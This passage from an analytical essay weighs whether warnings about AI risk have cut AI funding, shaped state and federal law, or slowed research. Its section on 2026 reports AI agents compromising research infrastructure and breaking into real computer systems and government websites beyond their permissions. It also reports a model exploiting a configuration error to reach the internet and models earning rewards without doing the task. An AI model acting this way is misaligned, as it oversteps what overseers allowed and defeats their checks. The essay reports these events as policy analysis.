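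The Pentagon looks like an exception. The request would have raised its research budget by 23%, according to the Congressional Research Service, but cut its AI research by about a quarter, on NITRD's figures. Most of this difference comes from one-off money. The 23% rise depended on $37 billion that Congress would have to approve separately, and the Pentagon's AI research in 2025 had included a supplement of $100 million. Without those sums, its AI research would have fallen by 16% and its research as a whole by 18%. DARPA also requested less for AI but $270 million more for electronics, which makes fear of powerful computers an unlikely reason for the cut.

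The 2027 budget request follows the same pattern. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that the administration wanted to cut nondefence research by 10% and take $5 billion from the National Institutes of Health, while spending $1.2 billion on AI supercomputers at two national laboratories. Lofgren's complaint about the undistributed $1.4 billion also fits this pattern, since officials reportedly wanted some of it for AI. American scientists have good reason to worry about their grants, but the danger has come from a government that is enthusiastic about AI.

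### Britain

Britain is a useful comparison because its government took the warnings unusually seriously. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about $1.6 billion in British public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024. More than a quarter of that, $454 million, came in 2024, the year after Britain held an international summit on the dangers of frontier AI. These contracts pay for AI products as well as research, so they are only a rough guide to what researchers received.

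In 2023 the same government promised both £100 million for a team to study the risks of frontier AI and about £900 million for computers for researchers, including a very large one in Edinburgh. The next government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects in August 2024, including the Edinburgh machine. This was a loss for AI research, but ministers said that the previous government had never set the money aside, and in 2025 they revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. If the cancellation had come a few weeks after the summit instead of nine months, people might well have blamed the summit for it.

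### Investors

Stanford HAI also publishes a yearly total, in billions of dollars, for corporate investment in AI worldwide. It combines private investment, such as venture capital, with acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Investment | Change | Warnings that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% | Open letter, Washington panel |
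| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% | |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% | |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% | |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% | |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% | |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% | |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% | |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% | Pause letter, statement on extinction |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% | |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% | Call to prohibit superintelligence |

Investment in AI grew by about 32% a year in the two years to the end of 2015 and by about 46% a year in the three years after. There is no sign in these figures that the 2015 dispute over the warnings hurt investment.

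Total AI investment fell by 44% over 2022 and 2023, and 2023 brought the best-known warnings yet. But most of the fall came in 2022, before the pause letter, when central banks were raising interest rates and technology shares were falling. Acquisitions accounted for three quarters of the further drop in 2023, and private investment fell by only 8%.

Funding also grew for the kind of AI that the warnings were about. Funding for generative AI, the broad category that includes GPT-4, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times its 2022 level, according to an earlier edition of Stanford's index quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). This growth suggests that the letter did not scare investors away.

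The boom of 2025 went well beyond a few famous companies. Stanford HAI counts 28 private deals of more than $1 billion, up from 15 the year before, and the number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71%. Private investment rose by 160% in the United States, 32% in China and 7% in Europe. If alarm greatly reduced investment, American investment might have been expected to suffer most, since much of the loudest alarm has come from Americans. But the comparison is weak evidence, because the United States also has most of the companies that investors want to own, and the Chinese figures leave out large state funds.

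### Data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $23 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2015, according to their annual reports, and much of that went on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. In 2025 the same four companies spent about $410 billion. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion, and Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

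Other counts of capital spending (capex) include Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that the five companies' capex had grown by 70% a year since March 2023, also the month of the pause letter. Epoch used financial filings because the companies define capex differently when they speak to investors.

Capex is a poor measure of research spending. A company may use a data centre to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next, and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put the AI share of the five companies' planned spending at roughly three quarters. The companies plainly aren't frightened of building AI, but these figures don't measure how much money is available to an AI researcher with an unfashionable idea.

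Capex may well fall eventually for financial reasons, though people will then be tempted to blame the latest warning about AI. IEEE ComSoc reported that the companies were already borrowing to cover spending they used to pay for in cash. Epoch AI compares their capex with the cash their businesses bring in and points out that nothing will be left over if capex keeps growing on trend. A company in that position would have to slow down even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

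### A loss too small to see

Atkinson claimed that alarm would cost the field money. Rising spending doesn't refute him, because it might have risen more without the warnings. To refute him, someone would have to know how much governments and companies would have spent in that case.

The four companies' plans show how large a hidden loss could be. Growth from $410 billion to $725 billion is 77%. If they would have planned to grow by 82% without any alarm, their plans would have totaled about $745 billion, and alarm would have cost the industry about $20 billion in a single year. That is nearly five times what the federal government spent on AI research in 2025, but nobody could detect the loss from the $725 billion total alone.

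Forecasts aren't accurate enough to reveal such a loss either. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc reported forecasts of just over $600 billion in capital spending for the five companies in 2026. A few months later, four of the five were planning to spend a total of $725 billion. If the December forecast were treated as what the companies would have spent without the warnings, it would follow that the warnings had raised spending by more than $120 billion. Estimates of past investment also change. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites an earlier edition of Stanford's index, which put private AI investment in 2022 at about $93.5 billion. The 2026 edition gives $113 billion for the same year.

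A better test would compare spending that the warnings should affect with similar spending that they shouldn't. If public warnings about general-purpose models scare investors, money for those models should grow more slowly than money for, say, AI that reads X-rays. In 2023 it grew faster. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had made investors much keener on the same models that the letter warned about, so the comparison can't show whether the letter had a small effect of its own.

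Share prices react within hours, so researchers could use them to test Huang's claim that pessimism scares investors away, which the spending totals can't do. Suppose that an AI company's shares usually move by about 2.5% a day, relative to the market, for reasons nobody can identify. If a single warning lowered the price by 1%, researchers couldn't distinguish the fall from these random movements. If they averaged the results of 25 separate warnings, the random movement would shrink to about 0.5% (2.5% divided by the square root of 25), and a typical fall of 1% would start to be noticeable. They would have to choose warnings that surprised investors and leave out days with a security breach or a new model. For most of the period since 2015, they would also have to study suppliers such as Nvidia, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares.

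A small effect would be easier to detect in federal budgets than in capex, because the budgets are so much smaller. A five-point difference in the growth of research mainly about AI would be about $120 million a year, which is large enough to see in NITRD's tables. The Pentagon's one-off supplement in 2025 was about the same size, so a researcher would have to check what caused any difference before attributing it to alarm about AI. The cleanest method would be an experiment with people who advise legislators on budgets. Researchers could give them all the same briefing on AI, include a warning of catastrophe for only half of them, and ask both groups how much they would spend. Even then, the advisers' answers might not match how Congress would vote.

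The federal figures make it hard to believe that alarm had a large effect on AI research as a whole, since AI kept its share of the money even in a year when the White House tried to cut a third of it. Alarm could still have affected a particular grant or committee.

### Whether warnings attract money

Some critics make the opposite complaint, that the warnings bring too much money into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are two good examples, because people who were afraid of AI helped to start both.

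Russell and Tegmark cited OpenAI in 2015 as "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history". That description fit only the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the company said that while it depended on donations it had received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, which is less than a seventh of the promised amount. OpenAI also published an email in which Musk urged the founders to announce a much bigger number than $100 million, so that they wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. Russell and Tegmark couldn't have known this, but it makes OpenAI much weaker evidence for their claim that funding was flourishing.

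The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they wanted more attention to safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years warning about AI and funding research on its risks, led the company's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to work on existential risks, led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022. It later emerged that he had stolen money from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange.

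The donations to OpenAI and these two rounds total about $840 million. That is tiny compared with the $582 billion that companies and investors put into AI in 2025, but it came early, when few ordinary investors would have paid for such work. Each company later raised far more from people who expected to make money. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic raised $13 billion that September. Fear seems to have motivated the early funding of these two companies, and hope of profit almost all of their funding since.

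Critics also make the broader claim that talk of extinction encourages everybody else to invest in AI by making it sound powerful. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk sets nations racing to develop AI and benefits technology companies. Some critics say it also helps the companies recruit, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings raised investment. Investment did rise as the warnings spread, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it made investors more interested in AI and also made more people worry about it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised several of the best-known warnings, but readers can judge the argument without trusting him. The same objection applies to Atkinson, since two things can rise or fall together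 without one causing the other.

Their explanation works for the boom after 2022 but leaves out where ChatGPT came from. OpenAI, which made it, exists partly because Musk was afraid of what Google might build. So alarm may have contributed to the boom, though less directly than the critics had in mind. But Google already had similar language models in 2022, and somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two even without OpenAI.

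The critics' broader claim also conflates promises of human-level AI with warnings that it might kill everyone. Thais argues, plausibly, that talk of human-level AI has drawn a good deal of investment and that investors' impatience rewards researchers who exaggerate. But a company can promise human-level AI without warning of extinction. Meta's executives, for example, have mostly dismissed talk of extinction, yet Meta is one of the four companies behind the $725 billion. Companies can evidently raise and spend enormous sums without such warnings, even if a little alarm makes the promise sound more convincing.

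Governments may respond more to a rival than to a danger. NITRD justifies federal spending on better computers by saying that America "is in a race for global technology dominance". Fear of Japan similarly led the Pentagon to spend on computing in the 1980s. A warning that superhuman machines are coming could strengthen this motive if officials hear only that someone will get them first. That would be a bad result for the people giving the warning, but not the loss of funding that Atkinson feared.

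### Money for AI safety research

Atkinson predicted that alarm about AI would move funding from building it to controlling it. If that had happened, AI safety research should now receive a noticeable share of all AI funding.

Spending on AI safety in 2023 was almost certainly tiny compared with corporate investment in AI. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), Stephen McAleese estimated that Open Philanthropy, probably the largest donor in the field, spent about $46 million on AI safety that year. Corporate investment in AI was $201 billion, more than 4,000 times as much. Other donors and governments also gave money, and the British government's £100 million was more than twice Open Philanthropy's figure, though it was meant to last for more than a year. But even if the true total was ten times Open Philanthropy's spending, it would have been less than a quarter of 1%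 of corporate investment, and far below the $300 billion a year recommended for the United States alone in most of Jones's simulations.

Nobody can give a reliable total for spending on AI safety, mainly because companies do much of the work and don't publish what it costs. People also disagree about what counts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety research and is now an ordinary step in making a product, so including it would raise the total enormously. Someone who accepts Anthropic's description of its own purpose might count most of the company, while someone who thinks it is speeding up a dangerous race might count only a few of its teams, or none.

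It is hard to tell from public accounts how much is spent on AI safety. NITRD lists "AI security and resilience" among the aims of federal AI research but doesn't report how much of the funding goes to it. Stanford HAI combines infrastructure, models, research and governance in a single category, which attracted $143 billion of private investment in 2025. Presumably nearly all of that went to building AI.

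Promises about safety spending are no more reliable than those made at OpenAI's founding. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. An estimate of safety spending based on 2023 press releases would have included the full amount promised.

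## Whether laws and incidents have slowed AI research

AI research can slow even while its funding grows. Legislators may restrict what researchers build, or a company may stop training a model after something goes wrong. Atkinson and Huang fear that frightened people might pass laws that slow research. In 2015, Russell and Tegmark were more worried about accidents. Several AI companies had accidents in 2026.

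### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California nearly adopted the first American law aimed mainly at preventing catastrophes from AI. The bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors, and remain able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass casualties or similar damage.

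Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose collection of labelled images helped start the deep learning boom, became the best-known critic of what the bill would do to research. In an essay for *Fortune*, Li (2024) called the bill a "death knell to academic AI". She predicted that developers who were liable for other people's misuse of their models would "pull back and act defensively". She also worried about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off, she argued, and computer science students would lose the models they learn from.

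Li conceded that universities' own models were too small for the bill to cover, but she worried that they would cross the threshold if governments gave universities the computing power she wanted for them. Until then, her prediction of a death knell depended on what companies would do with their open models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Li was reportedly developing an AI start-up, which gave her a reason to dislike the bill, but academics do depend on open models regardless of her motives.

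The bill's supporters thought she had misread it. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered her point by point. He wrote that developers would not have to predict every use of a model, only to take "reasonable safeguards" against a short list of extreme harms, and that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily. If he was right, the bill would have cost the companies little, though it would have changed their behaviour less than its supporters hoped. Bengio (2024) expected the bill to encourage more research on AI safety. One of its sponsors pointed out in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that it also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Academics could therefore have gained from the bill too, although legislators would still have had to find money for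 the cluster.

Amendments met some of the objections. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", so a company would not have needed to be able to shut down copies that students had already downloaded. This removes much of Li's case against the shutdown rule. According to Bustamante, on 15 August, nine days after her essay, the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. An opinion article in Time called some of the changes "less bad" but argued that the cost of compliance would still discourage companies from publishing models that academics need to study safety. This is a better argument than the one about the shutdown rule, because the bill could hurt academics in this way even if it didn't cover them.

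Both chambers passed the final bill, by 48 votes to 16 and 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of by what people used them for, and he thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but didn't mention any harm to academic research.

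Atkinson would see the legislature's votes as the kind of reaction he had predicted, and he would share Newsom's concern for innovation. But Newsom's main objection could lead to laws that are much worse for universities. Many universities can train a small model that helps to design proteins, though hardly any can train an enormous one. If legislators regulated models by how dangerous they seemed instead of by size, the laws would cover laboratories that SB 1047 would not have.

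### Whom the later laws cover

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. California Compute's *Fei-Fei Li*, a page on an unofficial website, credits their report with shaping SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The page also says that Li co-signed a statement welcoming the new law. SB 53 mostly requires openness. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and they may not punish employees who reveal dangers.

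New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and rewrote it before it took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and the law will apply from January 2027.

The changes favoured researchers and small companies. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the first version defined large developers by their spending on computing, and the final version by their revenue. The first version also covered some distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a bigger one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves these out. The academic exemption also became simpler. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency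 Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the original exemption covered only research that the university did not later assign to somebody else, so a group that transferred its model to a start-up could have lost the exemption.

The European Union's AI Act covers much smaller models. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply above 10^25 operations, and the European Commission treats models as general-purpose from about 10^23.

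| Law | Training threshold | Developer threshold | Exemption for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, first version | Over 10^26 operations, or $5 million spent on distilling a frontier model | Over $100 million spent on computing in total | Academic research not later assigned to another party |
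| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Over 10^26 operations | Full duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Academic research at accredited colleges and universities |
| EU AI Act | About 10^23 operations for basic duties, 10^25 for the strictest | None | Models made only for scientific research, and research before release |

#### A university group

Suppose a university group has 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would be a large cluster for a university, and gets about 400 trillion useful operations a second out of each. Performing 10^26 operations would take it almost eight years and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour for each chip. The group is therefore well outside the American laws if it trains its own models.

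It could reach the European threshold of 10^25 in under ten months, for about $14 million, and 10^23 in three days, for about $140,000. But it would have no duties under the AI Act as long as the model was only for research. If it released the model for general use, it might have some, though people who publish a model openly and free of charge have fewer. They mainly need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, unless the model is above 10^25.

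The group's position is less clear if it modifies somebody else's model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the count of operations includes the original training and any later modifications. A professor who spends a week adjusting an open model that a company trained with 10^26 operations might not know whether she has become a frontier developer. New York's academic exemption covers her, but California has no such exemption, so she might need legal advice there.

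The revenue threshold doesn't help universities much either. Legislators presumably included it to spare start-ups, but Stanford takes in several billion dollars a year. If one of its groups used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, California might have to treat Stanford like OpenAI. New York avoided this problem and also exempted Empire AI, a computing centre that the state's universities share. Empire AI is the kind of public investment Li wanted, so New York, unlike California, has dealt with the case that worried her.

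Her worry will also become more realistic as computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $140 million now will cost $35 million in five years and less than $9 million in ten, which a rich university could afford. For now, though, none of these laws requires much of academics, and the most likely harm to them is still that companies might publish fewer open models.

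#### Measured effects

Nobody seems to have measured whether these laws have slowed research, and it is early to try. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. A study could look for companies that stopped publishing their models once these were large enough to be covered, but only a handful of companies train models that large, and they have commercial reasons to keep their best ones private regardless of the law.

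Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, expected the federal government to gain about $600 billion by 2035 if it overrode state AI laws. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and has little bearing on how fast researchers work.

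#### Whether Washington will override the states

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng argued that one unproductive state law might stifle AI development in every state and perhaps around the world. A state law can have effects elsewhere, since a company can hardly train a separate model for each state. Because of this risk, Ng wants preemption, in which a federal law would override state ones.

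Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework. The Federal Trade Commission said in a draft statement in July that federal rules implicitly override some state laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. These efforts may still have had some effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI.

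The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would apply only to developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its Republican and Democratic authors first proposed that it stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November the Democrat, Lori Trahan, proposed instead that it override only weaker state laws. States could then presumably keep any stricter rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him once Democrats control the House in January.

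State politicians from both parties have resisted federal preemption. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants Washington to handle national and international risks, and states to keep governing how people use AI in areas such as consumer protection. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objecting to even a temporary federal override because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His bill would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

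The outcome matters a good deal to OpenAI and Anthropic but not much to the university group with 1,000 chips, which is too small for either the state laws or the federal bill to cover. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban is the only bill now in Congress that would stop some research rather than ask companies to describe it.

### What companies stopped in 2026

Russell and Tegmark predicted in 2015 that local failures to control AI might slow research by reducing public confidence. In 2026 companies lost control of some of their agents and slowed down, though it is less clear that public confidence had much influence on the slowdown.

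OpenAI's first pause began on 20 July, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. It shut down a service used for training and soon restored it with tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well, often while using tools that could reach other computers. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then and started on 28 August. Other work had continued throughout, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or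 customer-facing products".

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems in three cases during an outside evaluator's tests, because somebody had left an internet connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability, briefly paused its own tests, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both companies had stopped some work over safety. By 31 August Anthropic had restarted the tests and most of the training, but some risky environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

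OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered the training and internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the start at 20 September, based on the 11-day length. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. OpenAI probably stopped the affected training first and widened the pause later.

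| Company | When | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks from July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training in stages during August, with the largest run last |
| Anthropic | Several weeks after the July incidents | Tests of hacking ability and riskier training environments | The tests and most training by 31 August |
| OpenAI | 6 to 11 days in September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Both on 1 October |

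OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. This affected customers more than researchers, since OpenAI can still study the model.

#### How much research OpenAI lost

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days at most. If they had stopped all of its research, OpenAI would have lost about 7% of a year's work. The actual loss was smaller because researchers used the computers for other work.

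OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how one incident affected the company's research during a week in August. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that Astra, then its most advanced model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on the model. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but they used 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power, and that the total dropped by only about 2%.

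Among researchers running experiments, the number of experiments per person also reached a record in August, the month of the restrictions. OpenAI warns that it had more computers than in 2025, and many experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less than a few on the best one. All the figures come from OpenAI, which has an interest in appearing both careful and productive. Still, they suggest that a pause on one model mostly redirects research, and that slowing a company's overall progress would require limiting its computing power.

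The new safeguards may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, so the same computers can do about a sixth less of that work for as long as the monitoring lasts. By comparison, investigating the Hugging Face break-in was cheap for a company that raised $40 billion in a single month of 2025. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) guessed that OpenAI had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for the investigation.

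Some of the lost time also went into research on AI safety. Most of the Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August were meant to test safety and security improvements, and OpenAI moved its safety work into the new, more secure environments first. During the September pause, it set agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. They found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI, found more weaknesses in a separate review but hadn't checked whether OpenAI's repairs worked. For a few weeks, OpenAI therefore favoured research on controlling AI over research on making it more capable, as Atkinson had expected frightened funders to do.

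#### Public confidence

Russell and Tegmark were right that failures of control would slow research, although the slowdown has been short so far. They were probably wrong about how, at least in July. OpenAI shut down its training service the day it discovered the problem, before the public could react to the company's part in the break-in, because it was afraid of what its agents would do next.

The public may have mattered more in September. Condon described AI companies as under pressure from lawmakers and experts, and OpenAI widened its pause just after disclosing embarrassing news about government websites. Trump, however, told reporters that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Investors also seem to have stayed confident, as Anthropic's share offering two months later set a record. Nothing so far resembles Italy closing its nuclear reactors after Chernobyl.

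The companies might also have paused for longer if they had less to lose. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying by a fixed amount. Axios doubted that market pressure would allow this. In 2015, Russell and Tegmark worried that a failure would slow research too much. They didn't consider that competition may keep a company from slowing down enough.

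### Whether the incidents or the warnings caused the pauses

Warnings about AI may have contributed to the pauses, even though the pauses followed break-ins rather than open letters. People at these companies had heard such warnings for years, and some had joined because of them. Without that history, they might have treated the break-ins as ordinary security failures, and journalists might have written fewer articles about an industry losing control.

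OpenAI's account of the summer lets us separate some of the causes. Any company would have shut down a system after finding intruders in it, so the July shutdown can be explained without alarm about AI. The restrictions of 7 August came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules about dangerous capabilities that it first published in 2023, when alarm about AI was spreading. Evidence of what Astra could do triggered the restrictions, and they might have followed even if no agent had escaped. OpenAI also held back its largest training run until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. An ordinary software company wouldn't have thought of that, because the idea comes from people who had worried about AI's long-term effects.

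Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the incidents became public. In April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Its models had been finding ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly, and its staff could no longer check new environments as fast as colleagues produced them. During the freeze they found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and some researchers switched from training models to working on safeguards.

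However, faulty training environments also make worse products, so Anthropic had commercial reasons for the freeze. Meta delayed its Muse model even though its executives mostly dismiss talk of extinction, so a company evidently doesn't need to fear extinction to delay a model. Measuring how much longer companies wait when they do fear it would take more cases like Meta's.

If the warnings did make companies more willing to stop, Atkinson would see that as a harm and Russell as a benefit. The warnings would have slowed research slightly, as Atkinson feared, by making people quicker to repair something that was already going wrong. The weeks of delay seem worthwhile if the repairs prevented a worse break-in, but nobody can check whether they did.

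### The Texas pause

Some delays to AI in 2026 had nothing to do with agents escaping. In August, Texas paused approvals for data centres to connect to its electricity grid. A big data centre can use as much power as a city, whatever its computers are used for.

The Texas pause takes effect much more slowly than OpenAI's did. It leaves existing data centres running, so researchers would notice nothing at first, but a year or two later they might have fewer new computers than they had expected. They also couldn't get around it by switching to a different model, as OpenAI's researchers did in August. A long delay in connecting data centres could therefore slow AI research more than all the pauses that followed the break-ins, even if fear of superintelligence played no part in the delay.

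## What warnings do to public opinion and to work on present harms

Atkinson feared that warnings about AI's long-term effects would take money from AI research as a whole. Other critics want more scrutiny of AI. Their fear, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information.

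Experiments suggest that warnings of extinction have a weak effect on the public, and that warnings about jobs, children or the environment are better at making people want to act. Both complaints depend on the assumption that extinction warnings strongly affect the people who hear them.

### Who holds the distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, soon after Hinton and Altman signed the statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes their complaint that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

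Several researchers agree with the editors. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in those companies. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

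AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* applies the hypothesis to European law. It reports that the president of the European Commission cited the 2023 statement in a speech, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence fits the hypothesis, but she could have wanted a weaker law for other reasons, such as helping European companies compete.

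The claim about money is easier to state precisely than the one about attention. Suppose a foundation has $10 million a year for work on AI and gives $4 million to research on controlling future machines, leaving $6 million for problems like biased hiring software. But if the $4 million came instead from a donor who feared extinction and would otherwise have spent it on preventing nuclear war, research on present harms has lost nothing. So critics would have to show both how much money goes to long-term safety and where it would have gone otherwise.

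### Two replies

Price, a philosopher who used to direct research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered *Nature* with the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while their own engineers guessed the rate was more like one in 100.

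Price suggested the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everybody. Leading scientists have put the danger from AI far higher, so he thought that anyone dismissing it had to meet a very high standard of proof, and that *Nature*'s editors had not come close. The comparison is hard to apply because nobody knows what corresponds to a single flight. If it is the training of one frontier model, and companies train 100 a year, the limit would allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 every year.

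Price's rule is a good answer to people who say the danger isn't worth discussing. It doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because a danger can deserve serious study even if the money for studying it comes out of research on present harms. Price accepted that funders have to make choices, but he wanted them to treat near-term and long-term risks together, partly because regulators will have to deal with both.

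Swoboda and colleagues took the hypothesis apart in more detail. They turned what critics had said in the press into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate debates about policy while asking to regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
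- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harms of today's AI.

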